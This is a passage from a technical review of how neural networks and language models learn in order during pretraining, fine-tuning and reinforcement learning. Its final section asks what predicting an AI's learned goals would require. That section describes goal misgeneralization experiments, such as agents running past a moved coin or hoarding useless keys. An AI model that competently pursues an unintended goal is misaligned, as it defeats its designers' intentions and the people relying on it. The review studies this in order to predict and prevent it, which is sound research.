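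*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that all the transformers in the Markov chain experiment trained on an unlimited supply of new sequences. A fixed training set could add a memorization stage.

### How "low-order statistics first" relates to the theories

The experiments differ in how close they come to the conditions of the theory, and in whether anyone derived the order.

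| Study | Optimizer | Starting weights | Basis for the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Singh and colleagues | Gradient descent | Small | Approximate derivation, confirmed in simulation |
| Refinetti and colleagues | SGD with momentum | Standard or pretrained | Derivation for one neuron, observation in deep networks |
| Belrose and colleagues | AdamW, with SGD as a check | No special choice reported | Informal argument and observation |
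| Rende and colleagues | SGD or AdamW | No special choice reported | Observation, with a partial explanation |
| Edelman and colleagues | SGD (minimal model), Adam (triples) | Constant (minimal model) | Observation, with a partial explanation |

The theories predict the beginning of this sequence. When a smooth network starts from small weights, its escape from the first plateau depends only on the average product of target and input. For two equally common classes labelled +1 and −1, that average is half the difference between the class means, the same first-order statistic that guides the single neuron. Linear networks can use only means and covariances. For independent ±1 inputs, a kernel also learns low-degree terms first, and a term of degree k reflects how k inputs jointly relate to the target.

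But the linear theories mainly predict the sequence in which a network learns directions within the second-order statistics, while the matched copies test all the statistics of a given order together. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the covariance matrix of a set of such images has 3,072 directions. A Gaussian copy includes all of them at once, so it can't show whether a network learned the strong directions before the weak ones.

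None of the exact theories explains why the order persists in pretrained networks or under AdamW. Belrose and colleagues offer an informal argument based on a Taylor expansion of the loss around the average input, in which higher-order statistics start with very small coefficients. These terms plausibly become important in order, but Belrose and colleagues haven't proved it. Refinetti and colleagues say that a similar expansion around the starting weights would fail early in a network that learns features. Yet the copies continue to match real data for much longer.

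The rule also cannot hold for every part of every target. For example, in the four-step staircase with the extra term z₅z₆z₇, the rule predicts that the network learns this isolated cubic term before the quartic one, but the theory of leaps predicts the reverse. Natural images and text may rarely contain such isolated high-order terms. If so, the rule would describe typical data rather than a general property of networks.

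*Position* raises the related possibility that networks learn the most common patterns first, and that common patterns in natural data may happen to involve low-order statistics and low frequencies. It also warns that "low-order first" is not a straightforward generalization of spectral bias, because spectral bias concerns the frequencies of the learned function rather than the statistics of the data. An experimenter could separate the effects of commonness and order by making a third-order pattern common and a second-order pattern rare in the same training set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers seldom manipulate training data in a controlled way at realistic scales, because it is expensive.

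## Language models during pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers usually train a language model in two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller data set or with a narrower aim, such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems. The developers of a few open models have published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at many points in pretraining. Researchers can test these checkpoints to estimate when a model acquired a skill, without training a new model. But checkpoint studies only observe training that has already happened, so it is harder for researchers to use them to explain the order of learning than to find it.

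### The order in which models learn simple tasks

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints to test the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which is that skills appear in a stable order shared by different models, and that combinations of skills appear after their parts. Their 91 tasks have short, unambiguous answers. The 53 simple tasks include copying a string, forming a plural, translating a word and naming a country's capital. The 38 composite tasks chain simple operations together. One turns "run" into "RUNNING", and another translates the Spanish "hola" into English and reverses the letters to give "olleh".

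The models have between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and come from four families. Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints of each, covering at most the first trillion tokens of training. They say they used nine models, but their main result covers 45 pairs of models, and nine models make only 36. Their main table includes a tenth model, Pythia-2.8B, which accounts for the difference.

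For each model, they ranked the tasks by the first checkpoint at which accuracy exceeded 80%. They compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.81 across the 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Every model learned copying and simple pronoun questions early. Next came changing between upper and lower case, then word forms, translation, and a long tail of harder and composite tasks. The result supports a shared ranking but not shared timing, because the models reached 80% accuracy at different times.

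### Why the agreement depends on the threshold

The agreement was much weaker when Liu and colleagues used a relative threshold, which a model passes when it reaches a given share of its own best score on a task. Their appendix compares four definitions, using nine models:

| When a task counts as learned | Mean correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60–0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60–0.96 |
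| 50% of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09–0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08–0.77 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that a relative threshold can mark different events in different models. Suppose a small model never exceeds 10% accuracy in translation and a large one reaches 90%. If the threshold is 80% of each model's best score, the small model passes it at 8% accuracy and the large one at 72%. A fixed threshold instead marks when a model begins to be able to do the task, which they think may be when it forms a circuit for that task.

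The treatment of failures could also explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues use a fixed threshold and put every task that a model never learned in a tie for last place. If two models fail at the same tasks, these ties alone raise the correlation. Two models that learn the same 50 of 100 tasks in unrelated orders would still have a rank correlation of about 0.86. A relative threshold almost eliminates the ties, because any model that ever scores above zero on a task reaches 80% of its own best score at some point.

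Some of the pairs fit this explanation. OLMo2-1B agrees more closely with Pythia-1.4B (0.92) than with OLMo2-13B (0.72), even though Pythia-1.4B comes from another family and was trained on different data. Models of similar size probably fail at similar tasks. On the other hand, lowering the threshold to 50% should leave fewer failures, yet the agreement increased. Comparing only the tasks that both models learned would show how much of the 0.81 comes from learning order.

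The result therefore shows that models reach a useful level of accuracy on skills in a similar order, which is a narrower claim than that they learn skills in the same order. Part of the agreement may be about which skills reach that level at all. The choice of threshold also matters for comparisons with theory. For linear and lazy networks, the learning time was when a mode reached half of its own target, and that target was the same for every network. A language model's best score depends on its size and training, so neither a fixed accuracy threshold nor one relative to the model's best score matches the theory exactly.

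### Composite tasks and their parts

In 54 of 76 cases (71%), the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. If a composite and its two parts emerged in random order, with no ties, the composite would come last only a third of the time. In 19 cases it came before one part, and in three it came before both. All three involved giving the first letter of a text. The suite has only 38 composites, so the 76 cases must include some of them more than once.

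However, the scoring makes this result more likely. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, with independent errors, it gets both right 72% of the time. So it would pass the 80% threshold later on the composite task than on the individual steps, even if combining them required no further learning. A composite that never emerges also satisfies the rule automatically. Twelve of the 38 composites end by reversing a word, and accuracy on such tasks usually stayed at zero.

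The pattern resembles a staircase target, in which learning one term increases the gradient for the next. To test this causal claim directly, researchers would have to remove the text that teaches one part and check whether the model learns the composite later than it otherwise would. They can't do this with the published checkpoints.

### Predicting one learning curve from others

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task changes during training without using any of that task's scores. They represented each task by a function vector, which for most models is the average internal state at the end of prompts the model answered correctly. They then predicted the composite task's accuracy curve from the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors.

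For 26 composite tasks, the average R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models, and the average error in accuracy ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points. This R² is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it measures their shape, not their level. A prediction that was always half the true accuracy would still score 1. When Liu and colleagues predicted from simple tasks alone, R² fell in most models and rose in two, but the average error grew by 13.5 points. The simple tasks helped predict the shape of a composite's curve much better than its level.

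Most accuracy curves rise during training, so the average curve of the other tasks might also correlate well with the hidden one. That average would be a useful baseline for judging how much the vectors add. The method can't forecast a training run before it starts, because it needs the other tasks' curves from the same run and can compute a task's vector only from a model that already answers some of the prompts correctly.

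### Short word sequences before long ones

Broader evidence supports an order based on word sequences. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model predicts the last word from how often it follows the previous n − 1 words in the training data. With n = 1, the prediction depends only on how common each word is. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared n-gram predictions with those of more than 1,400 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

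The models' predictions first resembled predictions based on single words, then on pairs, and so on up to five-word sequences. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones declined, especially in large models. The experiments with matched statistics found a similar order in small transformers, but Michaelov and colleagues found it in much larger models and on ordinary text.

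They also trained a transformer and two models without standard attention, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onward, the three architectures' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher, so attention can't be the reason for the shared order. But these models had at most 169 million parameters and trained on only about two billion tokens, so they provide little evidence about later training.

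Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities: how common a word is, its 5-gram probability (estimated from five-word sequences) and how similar its meaning is to the context. The share explained peaked early in training, when word frequency dominated the predictions. It later fell most in the largest models, but stayed above half. Much of what large models learn later, including skills that improve their benchmark scores, therefore falls outside the order these quantities describe.

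The timing was less consistent. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 models entered them later. Michaelov and colleagues found the same order in every architecture and data set they tried, so they suggest that predicting the next word may itself be the main cause of the order. One simple explanation is that a particular five-word sequence can't be more common than the pairs of words within it, so the model sees fewer examples of it.

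### Changing the data and the starting point

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted by word frequency, the age at which people typically learn the words, or the variety of verbs. Each run used the same pieces of text, so only their order differed. They also trained a model with one billion parameters using the random and verb orders.

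To look for phases, they recorded 14 properties of the weights, such as their overall size and singular values, and fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that divides a time series into a few recurring states. The runs went through the same sequence of states, and the order of the data mainly changed how long each state lasted. Because these states describe only the weights, two models could pass through the same states while learning individual skills in different orders.

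The order of the data still affected the results. When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb ordering in a small model, much of the accuracy advantage disappeared. They can't attribute this to the verbs alone, since sorting also changes which sources come first. Sorting by word frequency, for example, put more computer code early and more web pages late. Differences in training stability were clearest in the smallest models and had narrowed once models reached 410 million parameters.

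In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) changed the weights from which language training started. They first trained a transformer on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logical derivations written in symbols. They then replaced its input and output layers and trained the whole model, which has 254 million parameters, on about 100 billion tokens of text. It reached an average accuracy of 80% on 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model that started from random weights. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with symbolic training reached 80%, which may favour that training.

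Training on logic helped most with word forms, reading comprehension and composite tasks, so the starting weights probably affect the relative timing of skills as well as the speed of learning. We can't tell from the average scores for each category whether individual tasks changed places in the learning order. Another model, whose symbolic training used nested brackets, predicted text as well as the logic model by the end, but scored 7.1 points lower on the tasks. The training loss alone therefore doesn't determine which skills a model has learned.

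As in deep linear networks, the statistics of the new data are not enough to predict learning order when training starts from previously trained weights.

### Reproducible, predictable and derived orders

The checkpoint studies provide good evidence that a coarse learning order is reproducible, some evidence that other measurements can predict it, and little evidence that it follows from a solvable theory. A common cause is enough to make the order reproducible, and there are several candidates.

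One possible cause is frequency. Strings often repeat in text, but a country's currency is seldom named, and this is probably true of any large English corpus. Rare patterns contribute little to the average gradient, and Adam reduces this disadvantage without removing it. If frequency is the main cause, making a late skill more common in the data should cause the model to learn it earlier. Reordering the same text doesn't test this, because each pattern still appears as often overall as before.

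Models could also learn tasks in the same order because some tasks are harder, even if no skill depends on another. Harder tasks may need a more capable model, and both longer training and greater size make a model more capable. If so, the final scores of several small models should predict the order in which a large model learns the tasks. This forecast would be useful, but it wouldn't explain what makes a task difficult.

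Similar training data may also explain some of the agreement. Liu and colleagues included two models with seven billion parameters, Amber and Crystal, whose data emphasize natural language and computer code respectively. Their learning orders still have a correlation of 0.87, so the agreement persists despite a substantial change in the data mixture. But both corpora contain a great deal of English text, much of it probably from similar sources.

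All these models were also trained with Adam or AdamW. In linear networks, changing from gradient descent to Muon can reverse the order of learning. Checkpoints from models trained with Muon on the same data would show whether the order in which language models learn skills is equally sensitive to the optimizer.

Even after identifying one of these causes, researchers who wanted to derive the order from an existing theory would have to express a skill such as translation as a component of next-token prediction, measure its strength or kernel eigenvalue, and calculate when the model should learn it. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that real data distributions have been hard to characterize simply. They see behaviour that many systems share as a guide to what a theory should explain. The order in which language models learn skills is currently an example of such behaviour. The n-gram order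 is closer to a theoretical prediction, because researchers can measure the n-grams before training starts, but no exact theory yet gives the length of each phase.

### When fine-tuning is close to lazy

The lazy theory is more likely to hold in fine-tuning. A pretrained model may already have features that are useful for the new task, so it may need only small changes to its weights. In that case its kernel would hardly change, and the model would learn the modes with the largest eigenvalues first. But researchers would have to calculate the kernel from the pretrained weights, because the kernel of a randomly initialized network would not reflect what the model had already learned.

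Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour in RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in missing words. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They define kernel behaviour as fine-tuning in which the change in the output is approximately linear in the change in the weights and the gradients stay close to their values before fine-tuning. The kernel method performed comparably to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and eight of those 12 showed kernel behaviour.

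Malladi and colleagues set generous limits, which they acknowledge they chose by hand. The linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel's entries could be as large as 2, which would allow a typical entry to triple.

How closely the kernel method matched fine-tuning depended heavily on the prompt. To classify a film review, for example, a prompt can add "It was" and a blank, which the model fills with either "great" or "terrible". This makes the new task a special case of pretraining. Without such a prompt, the kernel method was up to 16 percentage points less accurate than fine-tuning on six tasks, but with one it was only about 3 points less accurate. Malladi and colleagues also proved that fine-tuning becomes lazy in the limit of infinite width if the pretrained model already solves the prompted task in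 that limit. Little error is then left to move the weights away from their starting values.

The kernel method failed when the prompt fitted the task poorly. One task, sorting questions by type, had only a colon as its prompt. With 16 examples per class, fine-tuning reached 80.3% on this task, while the kernel method reached 56.0%. A good prompt didn't guarantee lazy training. The kernel method could sort news articles by topic, but fine-tuning with Adam worked best at a learning rate large enough to take the model out of the lazy regime.

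Adam also requires a different kernel. Early in fine-tuning it behaves roughly like sign descent, so Malladi and colleagues replaced the usual product of two gradients with

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · sign(∇f(x′; θ₀)),

where θ₀ are the pretrained weights. This kernel isn't symmetric: training on x′ can affect x by a different amount than training on x affects x′. The standard ranking by eigenvalue therefore doesn't carry over directly. The formula applies only to early training, since Adam's later steps depend on the whole history of gradients.

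These experiments compared accuracies and kernels before and after fine-tuning. They did not test whether the model learned the kernel's modes in the predicted order.

### Weaker assumptions than a fixed kernel

Penalizing the squared distance from the pretrained weights can make fine-tuning lazier. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with squared loss and suitably smooth outputs, such a penalty keeps this distance below a fixed bound. Without the penalty, the paper's bound grows with training time. Even with it, the bound on the difference between the model's outputs and those of its linear approximation grows over time, so the proof is most useful for short runs.

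Rahimi Afzal and colleagues found that when the linear approximation was good, the kernel's eigenvalues correlated strongly with performance after training with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. A kernel computed before fine-tuning can therefore help predict how well fine-tuning will work. This result concerns final performance rather than learning order. The penalty also makes training lazy by design, so the result doesn't show how lazy ordinary fine-tuning is.

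The kernel's ranking of modes may hold even if the kernel changes. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes in size during fine-tuning but hardly changes in direction. As with silent alignment, a change in size alone speeds up or slows down the learning of every mode together, so the initial kernel would give the wrong timing but the right order.

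Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, assume only that the relative influence of one training example on others stays fairly stable. For a small step of gradient descent on example u, they approximate the change in the log-probabilities for another example o as

Δ log π(o) ≈ −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u).

Here K is the current kernel, G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw outputs for u, and A converts a change in raw outputs into a change in log-probabilities. Both A and G depend on the current probabilities, so even a fixed kernel doesn't by itself determine what the model learns.

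When training pushes down one answer's probability, it can also lower the probability of other answers. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and a training step lowers the raw score of the third. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become about 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second answer has lost about half of its probability, although the step didn't target it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They use it to explain why long training on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses can make even the preferred response less likely. In such cases, a forecast based only on which response the trainer prefers would get the direction of change wrong.

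### Straight paths in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model generates answers to problems and a program rewards the correct ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a straight line to each weight's value over the course of this training. In their main experiment, the line had an R² above 0.7 for more than 70% of the weights. The log-probabilities of tokens in fixed texts changed in a similar way. The pattern appeared in 13 settings with models of 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In supervised fine-tuning of the same base model, the weights' R² was typically about 0.4.

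Wang and colleagues found that the paths stayed nearly straight when they replaced AdamW with plain SGD, raised the learning rate tenfold or skipped supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so none of these choices explains the straightness. They attribute it to the noisy reward, which scores a whole answer by its final result. In their account, rare patterns get lost in this noise, while common ones add up to a steady drift. They also proved that under lazy training the update stays close to one fixed direction, the average gradient of the successful answers at the start. Because the proof assumes lazy training, it can't show that these models are lazy.

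A straight path over time is also different from lazy training. In the lazy theory with squared loss, the learned share of a mode follows the curve 1 − e^(−λt). A straight line fitted to this curve from time 0 to 3/λ has an R² of about 0.88, so an R² above 0.7 can't distinguish a straight path from an exponential one. A lazy model with many modes can also follow a strongly curved path, because it finishes learning them at different times. The lower R² in supervised fine-tuning is therefore compatible with the kernel behaviour that Malladi and colleagues found.

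If the paths were perfectly straight, every change would start at the beginning of training and continue at a constant rate, so there would be no learning order to predict, and even a staging prediction would fail. Wang and colleagues found that extending the lines from early training could replace much of the later training, making training 6.1 times as fast for the same performance, but they had to return to ordinary training periodically. The direction of change therefore probably shifts over longer periods, and an order of learning could still appear in those shifts.

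## What a prediction about learned goals would require

A system's learned goal is what it consistently acts to achieve, including in situations unlike its training. Theories of learning order predict only how the error on each component of the training task shrinks over time. An agent trained on game levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end may learn to seek coins or simply to go right. Both policies earn full reward in training, so we couldn't tell which one the agent has learned even from a perfect forecast of the reward curve.

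To predict the agent's goal, researchers would need six things:

1. a behavioural test in which the candidate goals lead to different actions
2. a measure of each candidate's strength that they can take before training
3. a theory of training that holds for the actual optimizer and for data the agent itself generates
4. a link between what the agent learns first and what it finally relies on
5. a rule for how it behaves outside its training conditions
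6. error rates over many training runs, with predictions recorded in advance.

### Two cues that always agree

Even when a network is exactly solvable, its goal can remain unclear. Suppose a label y is +1 or −1, and a linear network receives two cues, x₁ = 2y and x₂ = y. The cues always agree in training, so any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the data perfectly.

With squared loss, the gradient always points along (2, 1), so the weights of a single-layer network that starts near zero move in that direction until they reach w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.2. A fully connected two-layer linear network with small starting weights learns the same function. The first cue contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, or 80% of the output, and the second contributes 0.2. If the cues conflict, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1, the output is 0.6, which has the same sign as the first cue.

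The theory predicts this blend exactly, but it doesn't determine which cue is "the goal". The blend depends on the scale of the inputs, since cues of sizes a and b contribute in the ratio a² to b². When the cues conflict, which one the network follows also depends on their sizes in the test. If the opposing second cue has size 5 instead of 1, the output is −0.2, and the network follows the second cue. The order of learning doesn't identify the goal either, because the two contributions grow in a ratio of four to one throughout training.

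Changing the optimizer, the architecture or the starting weights changes the blend, although every network below fits the training data:

| Network and training | Final weights | Share from first cue | Output in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer, gradient descent from zero | 0.40, 0.20 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Single layer, Adam from zero | 0.33, 0.33 | 67% | 0.33 |
| A separate pair of weights for each cue, gradient descent from strength 0.001 | 0.49, 0.02 | 98% | 0.96 |
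| Single layer, gradient descent from weights 0 and 1 | 0, 1 | 0% | −1 |

Adam gives the cues equal weights because it rescales both gradients to the same size. In the last row, the network already solves the task perfectly with the second cue because of earlier training, so there is no error to change its weights.

### Tests that separate the candidates

Goal misgeneralization means that an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using agents trained by reinforcement learning in simple video games.

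In the game CoinRun, the agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. But it hit the coin more often than they calculated it would by accident if the coin were invisible, so the coin still had some influence. A blend of two cues, the coin and the end of the level, describes this behavior better than a single goal does.

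Every training level also ended in a wall, so the agent could have learned to head for the wall rather than to get the coin or go right. Further tests suggested that it had learned to go right rather than to head for the wall. In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest needed a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

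Separate tests like these don't show that an agent has consistent preferences. To test for consistency, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. For each of 108 agents, they gave every object a single score and used the scores to predict the agent's choices between held-out pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for 89.7% of these pairs. Training didn't require this consistency, because the agents only ever had one goal object at a time.

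Listing the candidate goals is harder for language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in grid worlds. The agent always succeeded when it needed a key to unlock a door on the way to its goal. But objects that looked like goals influenced it even when they had no use in the task. The paper suggests that the model may associate keys with progress in games. A test that compares only the goals in the prompt and the reward would miss such associations from pretraining.

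Researchers can meet the first requirement in small artificial worlds, where they choose the cues themselves. They can't use training performance in place of the test. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if a training environment is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one in other environments.

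### Measuring strength before training

In the two-cue example, the sizes of the inputs determine each cue's strength. The strength of real cues is harder to measure, partly because the categories people use may not match the features the network uses.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape. To investigate why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They found that the original environment shrank each image before the agent saw it, which made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. In a simpler maze that corrected this, most agents still chose the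 yellow gem over the red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

This happens because the agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. An agent can learn to detect the yellow line through either one. If it uses the green channel, it will follow a green line, which looks like a preference for shape. On a plain black background, an agent's choice between green and red lines explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The remaining variation and several unusual agents suggest that some agents also responded to shape.

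A solvable linear theory applied to the pixels could at least have identified the color channels as the relevant cues. On a black background, the yellow line is equally bright in the red and green channels, so the simplest version of the theory predicts that agents will rely on both equally. Many agents did show little preference between red and green lines, but others strongly preferred one or the other, so the prediction fits the average agent much better than individual agents. With textured backgrounds, the prediction would also require the statistics of the textures, which differed across the three channels.

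Another way to measure a cue's strength is to see how easily a network learns it alone. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained networks to say whether a handwritten digit was small or large. Each image also had a colour and a watermark that could help predict the label. To measure one feature, they shuffled the others so that only that feature was informative, and trained separate networks on the result. A feature counts as simple if a network needs few examples to learn it. This treats learning as data compression, in which using a feature on N examples costs

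L + N·D bits,

where L is the feature's complexity and D is the average number of extra bits per label that remain because the feature predicts imperfectly. The theory predicts that a network will use the feature with the lowest total cost. Suppose colour has L = 100 and D = 0.5, while digit shape has L = 1,100 and D = 0.1. Colour is cheaper up to 2,500 examples, and shape is cheaper beyond that.

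Marty and colleagues compared the predicted switching points with those of networks trained on all the features together, and found a correlation of 0.976 across their experiments. This is the best evidence here that researchers can measure the strengths of competing features without training the network they want to predict. The measurement still requires researchers to know the candidate features and shuffle each one independently. That is easy for coloured digits, but nobody knows how to do it for goals such as "be honest" and "appear honest".

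When fine-tuning is nearly linear, the pretrained model's kernel might provide another measure, but researchers would still have to specify which combination of kernel modes corresponds to each goal.

### From what comes first to what lasts

The first feature a network learns may remain the only one it uses. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gave an influential demonstration of this with data sets in which several features predicted the label perfectly. The paper measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. One feature needed a single piece, and the others needed several.

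Shah and colleagues tested what the trained networks relied on by randomly shuffling the values of some features among the test examples and leaving the others intact. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features had essentially no effect. The networks ignored the complex features even when the simplest one predicted the label less accurately. On images that combined a handwritten digit with a car or truck, they relied on the digit alone.

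The compression study found that the feature a network prefers depends on the amount of data and is not always the simplest one it has learned. In one experiment, networks trained on few examples relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on the digit's shape. In another, networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data but switched to the complex watermarks once they had enough examples to learn them. More data therefore made the networks more reliable in the first experiment but less reliable in the second. Real networks also changed gradually, blending the features near the predicted switch, whereas networks in the theory use one feature at a time. Each amount of data had its own training runs, so these experiments show how final reliance changes with the amount of data, not how reliance changes during one run.

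The optimizer matters too, since in the digit-and-pixel experiment SGD and Muon ended up favouring different cues.

A network's early reliance on a cue can also differ from its final reliance within the same run, as it did for linear networks with correlated inputs. In the two-cue example, suppose the label always follows the second cue, and the first cue now disagrees with it in 2% of the training examples. Only the weights (0, 1) fit these data exactly. For a single-layer network trained by gradient descent, the kernel's two eigenvalues are about 4.94 and 0.064. The network quickly reaches weights near (0.39, 0.19), with about 80% of its output coming from the first cue. It then shifts to the second cue 78 times more slowly, until the first cue has no influence.

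Langosco and colleagues tried something similar in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it elsewhere, and more randomization helped further. But in a maze, the agent kept using the upper right corner as a guide to the cheese until the cheese's position varied over quite a large region. The linear calculation helps explain why a few conflicting examples can matter and why their effect may take a long time to appear. But nobody measured the strengths of the cues in these games beforehand, so the calculation doesn't predict how much randomization an agent needs.

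### When the agent generates its own data

In supervised learning, the training examples don't depend on the network's answers, but in reinforcement learning, the agent's actions determine which situations it experiences next. For example, an agent that nearly always runs right in CoinRun gets little data on what happens when it turns back. The exact theories of learning order assume fixed data, so they leave out this feedback.

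Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, solve a simple model that includes it. The system chooses among fixed policies, each with probability wᵢ and average reward rᵢ. Let R be the current average reward over all of them, and let ηᵢ be the adjustable score that determines wᵢ through a softmax. Gradient ascent on the reward then gives

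dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R).

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the probability of every policy with less than the maximum reward goes to zero. They also prove that if two policies both earn the maximum, the one that starts with the higher probability becomes more probable relative to the other, because the system tries it more often.

Suppose that before reinforcement learning, two policies that always succeed have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and a third that always fails has 50%. By the time training has reduced the failing policy to 1%, the other two are at about 82% and 17%. Reward alone can't explain why the gap between them widens, since both earn the same reward. If one of them seeks coins and the other goes right, their initial probabilities largely determine which becomes more likely.

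Barzdukas and colleagues then built a language model that approximates such a mixture by training Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to answer as either of two characters. "Alice" answered questions correctly if they carried the label A and refused if they carried the label B, and "Bob" did the reverse. At first the model answered as each character about half the time. After reinforcement learning on label A alone, it almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B, although the questions were otherwise identical.

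The model correctly predicts which character survives, but Barzdukas and colleagues had put both characters in the system themselves. The theorem also assumes that training changes only how often the system uses each policy. In ordinary training, the policies also change, and new ones can form.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, allow a much wider range of policies but give less exact predictions. They replace the optimizer with a form of Bayesian learning, in which the probability of a set of weights depends on how well those weights perform. Performance is measured by regret G, the reward lost relative to the best policy. After n episodes, the theory favours policies for which

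nG + λ ln n

is small, apart from constants and smaller terms. Here λ, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. It is low when a large volume of nearby weights gives almost the same regret. As n grows, regret matters more relative to complexity, so learning should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. The theory covers data from the agent's own earlier policies by reweighting each episode according to how likely the current policy would be to produce it.

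They tested this in a grid world where an agent looks for cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere in the rest. Early in training, the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese when it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated complexity rose.

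This experiment comes close to predicting an order of learned goals, because a corner-seeking agent appeared before a cheese-seeking one. If training had stopped in the middle stage, the agent would have had the wrong goal. But Elliott and colleagues estimated complexity from checkpoints of the trained agent, and the theory describes an idealized learner rather than the steps of the actual optimizer. The theory supports ranking policies from simple to complex, but it doesn't predict when each would appear.

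The training objective can also affect which goal an agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst expected regret. Levels where the goals call for different behavior may be too rare to change the average much, but they can still determine the worst case. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly varied levels, although they didn't always find the policy the theorem describes. A designer who could train an agent to follow that policy would have less need to predict which of several goals it will learn.

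### A rule for behaviour outside training

Even with a complete description of the trained weights, we would need a rule to predict the choices they produce in new situations. Brown and Young propose such a rule for their mazes. Under this rule, each feature, such as red or cross-shaped, has a value for the agent. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and the agent chooses higher-valued objects more often.

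Their model also predicts how training changes these values. Let φ list the features of the goal object, and let S be a saliency matrix that describes how easily the agent learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. The model has a list of hidden variables w, and the feature values are Sw. If training runs to convergence without distracting objects, w changes from w₀ to

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ·Sw₀)/‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ,

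where 1/τ is the value the goal object ends up with. For two features with saliencies 2 and 1, no earlier training and 1/τ = 1, the formula gives w = (0.4, 0.2), as in the two-cue network.

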